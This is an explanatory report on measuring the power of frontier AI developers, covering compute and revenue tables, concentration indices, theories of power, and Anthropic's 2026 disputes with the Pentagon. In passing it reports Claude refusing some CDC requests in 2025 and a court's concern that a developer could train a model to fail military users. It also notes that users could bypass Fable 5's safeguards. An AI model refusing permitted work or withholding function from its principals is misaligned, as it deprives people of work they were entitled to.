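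The manual warns that power and material capabilities are not identical, and that evidence is mounting that they differ in important ways. Its compilers chose measures that most scholars accepted as parts of a country's strength, rather than trying to find the best predictor of who wins wars or negotiations. The warning also applies to rival indices, such as those of the Relative National Power project at the University of Denver, because they measure material capabilities too.

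### Matching inputs for a company

There is no agreed list of inputs for a company, but a reasonable one would be:

| Input for a state | Possible input for a developer |
|---|---|
| Military spending | Yearly spending on computing |
| Military personnel | Researchers and engineers |
| Energy consumption | Computing capacity in use |
| Iron and steel production | Revenue |
| Total population | Users |
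| Urban population | Paying customers |

The formula also needs a world total for each input, which requires a list of the developers to include. Correlates of War keeps a list of states, but there is no accepted list of frontier developers. An analyst who adds Alibaba and DeepSeek lowers every American company's share, even though those companies' resources haven't changed.

A developer's most obvious resource is the quality of its best model, but this does not fit the formula. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scores 156 on this index, with a likely range of 153 to 164. The scale's zero is arbitrary, like the zero on a Celsius thermometer, so a company's "share" of all the points would be meaningless. Analysts can rank the scores or compare the gaps between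 them, but they can't average them with shares of revenue.

Capability rankings also go out of date quickly. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

### Computing capacity

Most available figures on computing capacity are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers in December 2025. It measures capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains the conversion, which divides a chip's top speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

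| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order is uncertain. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Measured in electrical power, its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and everything else. Its best guess in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* was that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. The table's estimate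 for DeepMind is only about a third of the 5 million H100 equivalents that Google owns according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though some of those chips may not have been running yet.

A table of chip owners would look quite different from a table of chip users, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Rented chips still count as resource power, but the renter controls them only while the contract lasts. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An analyst who credits those chips to both SpaceX as owner and Anthropic as user counts them twice.

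### Revenue, spending and users

DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI belong to groups whose accounts combine AI with advertising, cloud rental or rockets. Group revenue is therefore a poor guide to the laboratory's finances, and only OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to compare. The quality of the evidence varies even for these two. Auditors check the full-year accounts in a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. They usually do not audit the quarterly figures in it, but the company is legally liable if those are misleading. Most figures for OpenAI come from anonymous sources who described investor presentations to reporters.

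| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 167, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (outside estimate) | 156, Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 (outside estimate) |
| Revenue in 2025 | — | $4.59 billion (audited) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $16.96 billion (self-reported in a filing) |
| Annualised revenue, November 2026 | About $50 billion (press report) | $81 billion (self-reported in a filing) |
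| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $567 million (self-reported in a filing) |
| Spending on computing, 2026 | About $50 billion planned for the year (outside report) | About $18.8 billion from January to September (calculated from a filing) |
| Users or customers | About 100 million paying users (told to investors, according to the press) | More than 11,900 customers that each brought in $100,000 or more in a year (self-reported in a filing) |

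Few rows allow a fair comparison. The capability scores are five months apart, and Anthropic has released Opus 5.5 since April. OpenAI's computing figure is a twelve-month budget, while Anthropic's covers nine months of actual expenses. Both companies mostly rent their computing power, so the capital spending appears in the accounts of the cloud companies that buy the chips, not in these figures.

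User and customer counts measure different things. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paying users are 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of about 1.2 billion people. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Ranking the two companies by users would therefore favour OpenAI, while ranking them by revenue per user would favour Anthropic.

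Revenue seems simpler, but Anthropic's annual revenue can be any of four figures, all of them correct:

- $4.59 billion in the calendar year 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).
- About $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. This follows from the revenue per employee and the headcount in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).
- $68 billion, if one multiplies the third quarter by four.
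- $81 billion as a run rate, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, takes from the company's latest filing.

A run rate is a projection, usually made by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison, 2026). It is informative about a fast-growing company, but it assumes that the latest month was typical, and the company can choose when to announce it. Anthropic published no income figures other than run rates until its prospectus came out in October, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

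Reports of OpenAI's annual revenue also differ, though by much less. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. But that month OpenAI told investors it was earning about $50 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure two months later. Recurring revenue may include contracts that have not yet brought in money, which could explain the gap. It is also possible that one of the reports is wrong.

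The two companies also calculate revenue differently, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). When a customer buys Claude through a cloud partner such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but probably not enough to change which company's is larger. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The marketplaces would have to keep more than 80 percent of those sales for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to fall to OpenAI's $10 billion.

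A net loss can also be a poor measure of a developer's weakness, because part of it may result from the company becoming more valuable. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Its operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was $693 million.

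### Concentration and the choice of market

Resource figures can also show how concentrated an industry is. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the companies' squared market shares in percent. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies gives 100. Squaring makes large companies count for much more than small ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

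The result depends heavily on where the analyst draws the boundary of the market. Suppose the four companies in the example hold only half of a larger market, and thousands of tiny firms hold the other half. Each company's share falls by half, the square of each share falls to a quarter of its earlier value, and the index drops from 3,000 to about 750.

Epoch's figures on AI chips show the same effect:

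| Market, end of 2025 | Largest shares (percent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used by the five American developers | 28, 26, 19, 16, 10 | About 2,220 |
| Computing owned by the five largest American cloud companies | 35, 25, 18, 16, 7 | About 2,440 |
| All AI computing in the world, by owner | 25, 17.5, 12.5, 11, 5 | About 1,240 to 1,380 |
| All AI computing in the world, by user | 11, 10, 7, 6, 4 | At least 325 |

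The figures by owner use Epoch estimates reproduced by longform.social, in H100 equivalents: Google has 5 million, Microsoft about 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle about 1 million. Together they have 71 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI. The upper figure of 1,380 assumes that no other owner has more than Oracle. The last row gives only a minimum because nobody has published how the remaining 60 percent or so is divided among its users.

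The right figure depends on the question. The first row is useful for judging how many companies could train the next leading model, and the figures for owners are useful for judging whether a few companies that rent out chips could cut off everyone else. The index also treats the companies as independent. Google competes with Anthropic, owns shares in it and rents chips to it, so there may be fewer separate rivals than the index implies.

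### Why GDP is the wrong yardstick

Market value and gross domestic product (GDP) measure different things, as the comparison of Nvidia with Japan showed. Market value can also change much faster than anything the company owns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reported that investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026. They had learned more about its finances, but it still had the same chips, staff and customers. A country's GDP would fall that much in a week only in a disaster such as a war.

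Revenue, like GDP, is an amount per year, but it includes the cost of inputs bought from other producers, whereas GDP counts only the value that each producer adds. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $3. Their combined revenue is $6, which counts the wheat three times, but they add only $3 to GDP, the price of the bread.

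Revenue and value added differ greatly for a developer that rents its computers. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion. Its computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. By a simple calculation, it therefore added at most $14.5 billion of value, and less after subtracting its other purchases. Its $81 billion run rate is not comparable to a country's GDP, which measures value added.

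Even a correct comparison of value added would not show that the company and the country were equally powerful, since a company can't tax anyone or pass laws.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a measure that goes beyond resources. They presented it at a conference on AI ethics in 2025. Its basic unit is a pair of actors, because they follow Robert Dahl in treating power as something that one actor has over another. They take four dimensions from his work:

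- **Bases** are the resources that actor A can use, such as money, data or computing capacity.
- **Means** are the ways in which A uses them, for example by hiring another organisation's researchers or passing a law.
- **Scope** is the set of things B does that A can affect.
- **Degree** is how much A changes the probability that B does each of them.

They add what it costs A to exert influence and what it costs B to comply. Everything in the tables above belongs under bases, which Kim and colleagues describe as inert until someone uses them.

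The index would cover at least four groups, and the paper suggests what to look at for each. Academia trains researchers and shapes scientific priorities, so one could measure how far companies adopt its research agenda. Civil society has public attention and policy expertise, which it can use to audit AI systems or challenge them in court. Governments buy AI and regulate it. The technology sector has money, data, chips, models and expertise. Laws that favour the sector would be one sign of its power over governments.

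To turn the design into numbers, Kim and colleagues intend to follow a handbook from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Fill in missing values.
4. Study how the indicators relate to one another statistically.
5. Convert them to a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
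7. Test how much the result depends on uncertain data and choices.
8. Go back to the data to see which indicators drive the result.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results.

The paper completes only the first step, so the index has no scores yet. For the remaining steps, it recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the answers after each round. Anonymity should help because someone from a small charity might not want to contradict a large company in open discussion.

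Filling in the index would take considerable work. The four groups form 12 directed pairs, because A's power over B differs from B's power over A, and each pair needs six entries. Splitting the technology sector into ten companies, which Kim and colleagues mention as an option, would produce 13 actors and 156 pairs. Without that split, the index could show technology companies as a group gaining on governments, but it could not compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

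### Baldwin's three pitfalls

Kim and colleagues also report three common mistakes that the political scientist David Baldwin identified in attempts to measure power. People often start from an incomplete idea of what power is, treat it as a single quantity that one number can describe, or reduce it to resources such as money.

A table of chips and revenue ranks developers by resources, and it is a mistake to call it a ranking of power. The manual for the Composite Index of National Capability distinguishes the two, but many people who use the scores ignore the distinction. Reducing power to one number is a problem because resources that help in one dispute may be useless in another. For example, a billion users may help a company resist an unpopular law, but they won't help it get scarce chips from a supplier.

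Kim and colleagues partly share this problem. They defend having an index partly by arguing that a single, easily understood measure influences policy, as the United Nations' Human Development Index has done. Yet they agree with Baldwin that the dimensions of power may not be comparable, and they want to publish a profile of each actor alongside the numbers. If the index succeeds, journalists will probably quote the numbers and leave out the profiles.

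### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic shows how much a composite can depend on its weights. It uses their computing capacity in December 2025 and their revenue in the third quarter of 2026. As in the index for states, each company gets a share of the total, but here the total covers only these two companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing capacity | 59.4% | 40.6% |
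| Share of revenue | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| Composite, equal weights | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Composite, 60 percent computing and 40 percent revenue | 50.5 | 49.5 |

Anthropic leads with equal weights, and OpenAI leads if computing counts for 60 percent. Equal weights are the usual choice when there is no strong reason to favour one input. More weight on computing makes sense if the question is who can train the next model, because new data centres take time to build even when a company has the money. Revenue should count for more if the question is which company could survive without new investors. The order changes when the weight on computing passes about 58 percent, and an analyst who publishes such a composite should report that threshold.

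The choice of data can also reverse the order. With annualised revenue of $50 billion for OpenAI and $81 billion for Anthropic, Anthropic still leads at equal weights. If the analyst instead uses the report of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, OpenAI leads by about 53 to 47.

Missing data can have a larger effect than either. Suppose the analyst adds weekly users as a third input and has a figure for OpenAI but none for Anthropic. Under the rule that Correlates of War uses for states, a missing value adds nothing to the total, and the analyst averages the remaining shares. OpenAI would then have 100 percent of the users and a score of 65.5, while Anthropic would stay at 51.7. The scores would add up to 117 instead of 100, and OpenAI would lead by 13.8 points only because the analyst did not know how many people use Claude.

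## Finding out whom a developer can influence, and who can influence it

To find out whether a developer can get a regulator, a supplier or a general to do what it wants, analysts study particular disputes and ask whether one side changed what the other did. Resource figures do not show this. Studying disputes is harder than counting resources, because the analyst has to estimate what would have happened without any pressure.

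### Dahl's test

In a 1957 article, "The Concept of Power", Robert Dahl turned his definition of relational power into a test of whether A changed what B did. He measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

power of A over B = P(B does *x* if A acts) − P(B does *x* if A does nothing)

If a senator has a 30 percent chance of voting against a bill on AI audits, and a visit from a developer's lobbyists raises it to 70 percent, the developer's power over that vote is 0.4. If she had always intended to vote against the bill, the developer would get the result it wanted but would have had no power over her. The figure can also be negative, for example when a threat makes her less likely to vote the way the developer wants.

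Analysts can't observe what B would have done without the demand, so they estimate it from B's earlier conduct, private documents, or what similar actors did when they faced no such demand. A finding about influence over B also applies only to the matter in dispute. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that mostly different people prevailed in each area.

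### Power without an open dispute

Dahl's test works best when somebody makes a visible demand. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful actors can also keep a matter from coming up for decision, which they called the second face of power. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) gives a well-known example. East Chicago, Indiana, passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but neighbouring Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel had done little open lobbying, but officials in Gary apparently expected it to object and avoided the subject.

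In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a third face of power, the ability to shape what others want so that they never object. For example, the residents of a steel town might come to see smoke as a sign of prosperity.

Critics replied that an analyst could blame hidden power for anything that fails to happen. Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring cities partly answers this objection. Lukes's idea is harder to test, because the analyst has to know what people would want if nobody had influenced them, and may substitute his or her own opinions. For example, a legislator who believes that American developers must stay ahead of China may have got the idea from a lobbyist, or from reading about China.

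Agenda control is just as hard to prove in AI policy. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that President Trump announced and then scrapped an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review new models before release. The government now asks companies to give it 30 days voluntarily. Pressure from developers could explain the change, but so could Trump's dislike of regulation. Drafts of the order, records of meetings and testimony from the officials who worked on it would help distinguish between these explanations.

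### Structural power and the power of business

Susan Strange, a British scholar of political economy, argued in *States and Markets* (1988) that the most important power is often the power to decide how things are done. She located this power in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. An actor who controls one of these structures can affect others without asking them for anything.

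*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies this to AI. Herrera looks for structural power in the control of models and data, and also of finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms. He thinks this power matters most for countries such as Spain and Chile, which may use AI widely without controlling anything it runs on. He presents his claims as concepts for later research to test, so analysts can use them to decide where to look for power but not to measure how much anyone has.

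Political scientists who study business divide power in a related way, which Doris Fuchs set out in *Business Power in Global Governance* (2007). Instrumental power is direct influence on decisions, through lobbying or campaign money. Structural power, in this literature, comes mainly from governments' need for investment and jobs, which companies can move elsewhere. Discursive power is the ability to influence how people describe a problem, and so which solutions seem reasonable.

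| Kind of power | Evidence analysts look for | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Lobbying and election spending, meetings, amendments that match a company's draft | Money may go to politicians who already agreed |
| Agenda control | Proposals that disappear before a vote, subjects that similar governments regulate | The proposal may have had other opponents, or no support |
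| Structural | Dependence on a supplier, time needed to replace it, threats to relocate | The threat may be a bluff, and the supplier may need the customer just as much |
| Discursive | Whose terms laws, judges and journalists use | A term may spread because it is accurate |

These kinds of power often occur together. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. The threat was an attempt at direct influence, but any force it had came from Europeans' wish to keep using ChatGPT. The final law imposed duties on general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. This doesn't show that the company had no influence, because the duties might have been heavier without its lobbying.

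### Lobbying, campaign money and regulatory capture

Instrumental power is the best documented, because American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported $24.4 million, but only part of that concerned AI, since Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and many other subjects.

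Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Developers and their backers are funding both sides, so an outcome that hurts one company may help another.

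None of these figures measures power in Dahl's sense. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. But venture capitalists and prominent Democrats in Congress also objected, and the governor gave reasons of his own, so it is hard to say how much the developers changed the odds of a veto. Spending can also influence people who never receive any money. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Other legislators might avoid AI bills as a result, whatever the effect on Bores.

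Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), studied regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve private interests at the public's expense. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

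- Agenda-setting, in 15 of the 17 interviews.
- Advocacy, including lobbying, in 13.
- Academic capture, in which industry influences researchers through funding and other ties, in 10.
- Information management, or control over what policymakers can find out, in 9.
- Cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to prestigious people from industry, in 7.
- Media capture, in 7.

The experts named agenda-setting more often than advocacy, yet the public figures cover only lobbying and campaign money. An analyst who relies on disclosure records will therefore miss much of what worried these experts. Seventeen interviews can show which channels experts notice, but the number of mentions is weak evidence of how strong each channel is or whether it changed any law. An analyst also needs a view of what the public interest required before calling an outcome capture, and people who think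 AI needs little regulation would not count a weak law as capture.

### Singh and Reuel's four-way scheme

Most of this work is about how companies influence governments. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object that this treats the two as opponents in a contest that only one can win. In their scheme, either side can use political, economic or technical means to strengthen or weaken the other. They give one case for each of the four combinations.

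| Relationship | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company weakens state | Meta in the United States and Russia | Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US election, and Russians used it to get around state media |
| State weakens company | The EU's digital laws and AI Act | Companies face audits, disclosure duties and fines |
| Company strengthens state | DeepSeek in China | Its models censor sensitive subjects and support surveillance |
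| State strengthens company | The United States under Trump's second administration | The government removed regulation and promoted Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure |

The scheme is useful because a company and a government can have several of these relationships at once. For example, the Pentagon strengthened Anthropic with a contract in 2025 and tried to exclude it the next year, while Claude strengthened the Pentagon throughout.

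Four cases, one per relationship, can't show how common each relationship is. Singh and Reuel also acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power either side gains or loses, and no way to tell whether a company meant to weaken a state. The Meta case depends heavily on intent, because Russian operatives were trying to influence the election while Meta supplied the platform they used. If Meta has power only when it gets someone to act differently itself, most of the power in this case was probably Russia's.

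The scheme also leaves out how each side responds to the other. Meta had weakened the Russian state's control of information, but it lost its access to the country when Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. In the American case, Singh and Reuel at one point describe the $500 billion for Stargate as a planned investment by the Department of Energy, but Stargate was a private venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The government gave the project valuable support but was not paying for it.

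### The Anthropic disputes, step by step

Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 suit Dahl's test unusually well, because the demands were explicit and a court made many of the documents public.

| Date | Demand | Likely conduct without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon tells Anthropic to remove all limits on lawful uses of Claude | Anthropic keeps its existing usage policy | Anthropic drops most limits but keeps two |
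| 24–27 February 2026 | The Pentagon threatens to blacklist Anthropic or compel it to supply Claude without the limits | Anthropic keeps the two limits | Anthropic keeps the two limits |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Agencies keep using Claude | Many agencies stop within days, but some military use continues |
| 3–5 March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk and orders its products removed within 180 days | The Pentagon and its contractors keep using Claude | The Pentagon cancels its contracts and begins removal |
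| March–September | Anthropic asks two courts to cancel the measures | The government keeps them in force | Anthropic wins in California and loses in Washington |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department tells Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic keeps offering both models | Anthropic switches both off for all customers, and the government lifts the order within three weeks |

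#### The refused contract terms

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits before, so the baseline is fairly clear. Anthropic's policy for defence work had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

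That autumn the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two. By Dahl's test, the Pentagon had considerable power over Anthropic at this stage, because the company gave up limits it would probably have kept otherwise.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had any power over the Pentagon. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. If both statements are right, the exceptions had not stopped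 the military from doing anything it wanted to do, and the dispute was about who would decide how it could use the models in future.

The government also accused Anthropic of wanting a say in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said the company had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its usage limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if a commander had to ask a supplier for permission during an operation, the supplier would have the most direct kind of relational power.

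#### The threats and the designation

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

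The threats therefore failed, and they may even have made Anthropic less likely to concede, since it is harder to give way once a dispute is public. But the talks continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". This suggests that the Pentagon was still trying to change Anthropic's conduct and was using the designation partly to bargain.

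Several agencies quickly followed Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed within about a week. The armed forces, which had up to six months to stop, kept using it in Iran. In April the White House was discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. The president could get agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but his administration didn't keep to the ban for long.

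Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Prospect reports that the company took market share from OpenAI in 2026 and may have gained customers by standing up to the government. Both could be true, but even a proven loss of billions would count as power on Dahl's test only if it led Anthropic, or another company watching, to act differently.

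#### The court rulings

The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in late March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She also held that the first statute concerned sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic was not an adversary.

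The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive.

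The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could control the Pentagon's use of its models, which matters a great deal in assessing the company's power. Lin found that the usage policy for defence work was only a contractual limit, and that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. On this account, the company could complain, sue or decline to supply the next model, but it could not stop a forbidden use.

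Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits through training, so that a defence system might fail when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by the time of the ruling the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, update it.

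Both sides tried to get the courts to adopt their description of the dispute, and success would be a sign of discursive power. Lin described a company that the government had punished for its speech. The majority in Washington described a supplier that had refused a contract term its customer considered essential. The government's supporters preferred the second description. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

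The two rulings leave Anthropic with a partial victory. Lin's ruling removed the broad ban Hegseth announced in February, which barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The surviving designation still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by late November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases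 since 2018.

#### The June suspension

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June is the clearest example of power in the dispute. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep selling its newest models, but it suspended them at once. It went further than the order required, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign nationals. The stated reason for the order was that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the more dangerous abilities of Mythos 5.

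The government failed to influence Anthropic in February but succeeded completely in June. In February it needed the company to agree to a contract, and Anthropic could refuse and lose a customer. In June it issued an order under export-control law, which Anthropic could not refuse without breaking the law. An analyst who asks only whether the government has power over Anthropic will miss this difference.

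The government's decision to lift the order is harder to interpret. If Anthropic first repaired its safeguards, the government got a lasting change in the product. If the company changed nothing, the government may have wanted mainly to show that it could switch the models off, or may have realised that it had overreacted.

### Where Dahl's test and a structural reading disagree

By Dahl's test, the Pentagon had little or no power over Anthropic on its main demand of 2026, since its threats did not change Anthropic's position. Analysts who take a structural view look instead at what happened to the terms on which every other developer sells to the military. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly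 agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat. Seventeen former national security officials argued similarly in October that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, some developers will drop a safeguard before negotiations begin. Dahl's test can't measure that influence because there will be no demand or refusal to observe.

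The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about Anthropic's power over the Pentagon. Anthropic had little by Dahl's test, but a structural analyst would point out that the military needed months to remove Claude and that the government soon wanted Mythos as well. Anthropic made little use of this dependence. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, whereas a company exploiting its position would have threatened to leave at once. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from.

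Structural power can be too easy to claim, because an analyst can find it even when nobody has changed anyone's conduct. Analysts should therefore say in advance what evidence would count against such a claim. For example, if other developers win limits like Anthropic's in new Pentagon contracts, the Pentagon has less structural power than Henderson fears. If the Pentagon has replaced Claude without much loss of capability, it never depended heavily on Anthropic.

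The main disagreement about the June order concerns people outside the United States. The government demanded nothing from foreign governments or companies, so by Dahl's test it did not try to influence them. Yet they lost access to two leading models and had no say in the decision. Prospect predicts that this will encourage other countries to develop their own AI, possibly using Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. If they do, the order will have reduced the dependence that gave Washington this power.

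## Working out whether developers are racing or waiting for assurance

No frontier developer can order another to slow down. Whether a developer slows down depends on what it would gain and on what it expects the others to do. A developer that would gladly slow down together with its rivals will still rush if it doubts that they would join in. When analysts see every developer rushing, they often conclude that none of them wants to slow down, but the rushing alone doesn't show this.

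### Four payoffs and three games

Suppose two developers have each built a powerful model, and each must choose between holding it back until safety tests are complete and releasing it at once. Game theorists give a letter to what a developer gets in each of the four possible cases:

- *R*: both developers hold back.
- *T*: it races while its rival holds back.
- *P*: both race.
- *S*: it holds back while its rival races.

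The order of these values determines which game the developers are in.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Better for both |
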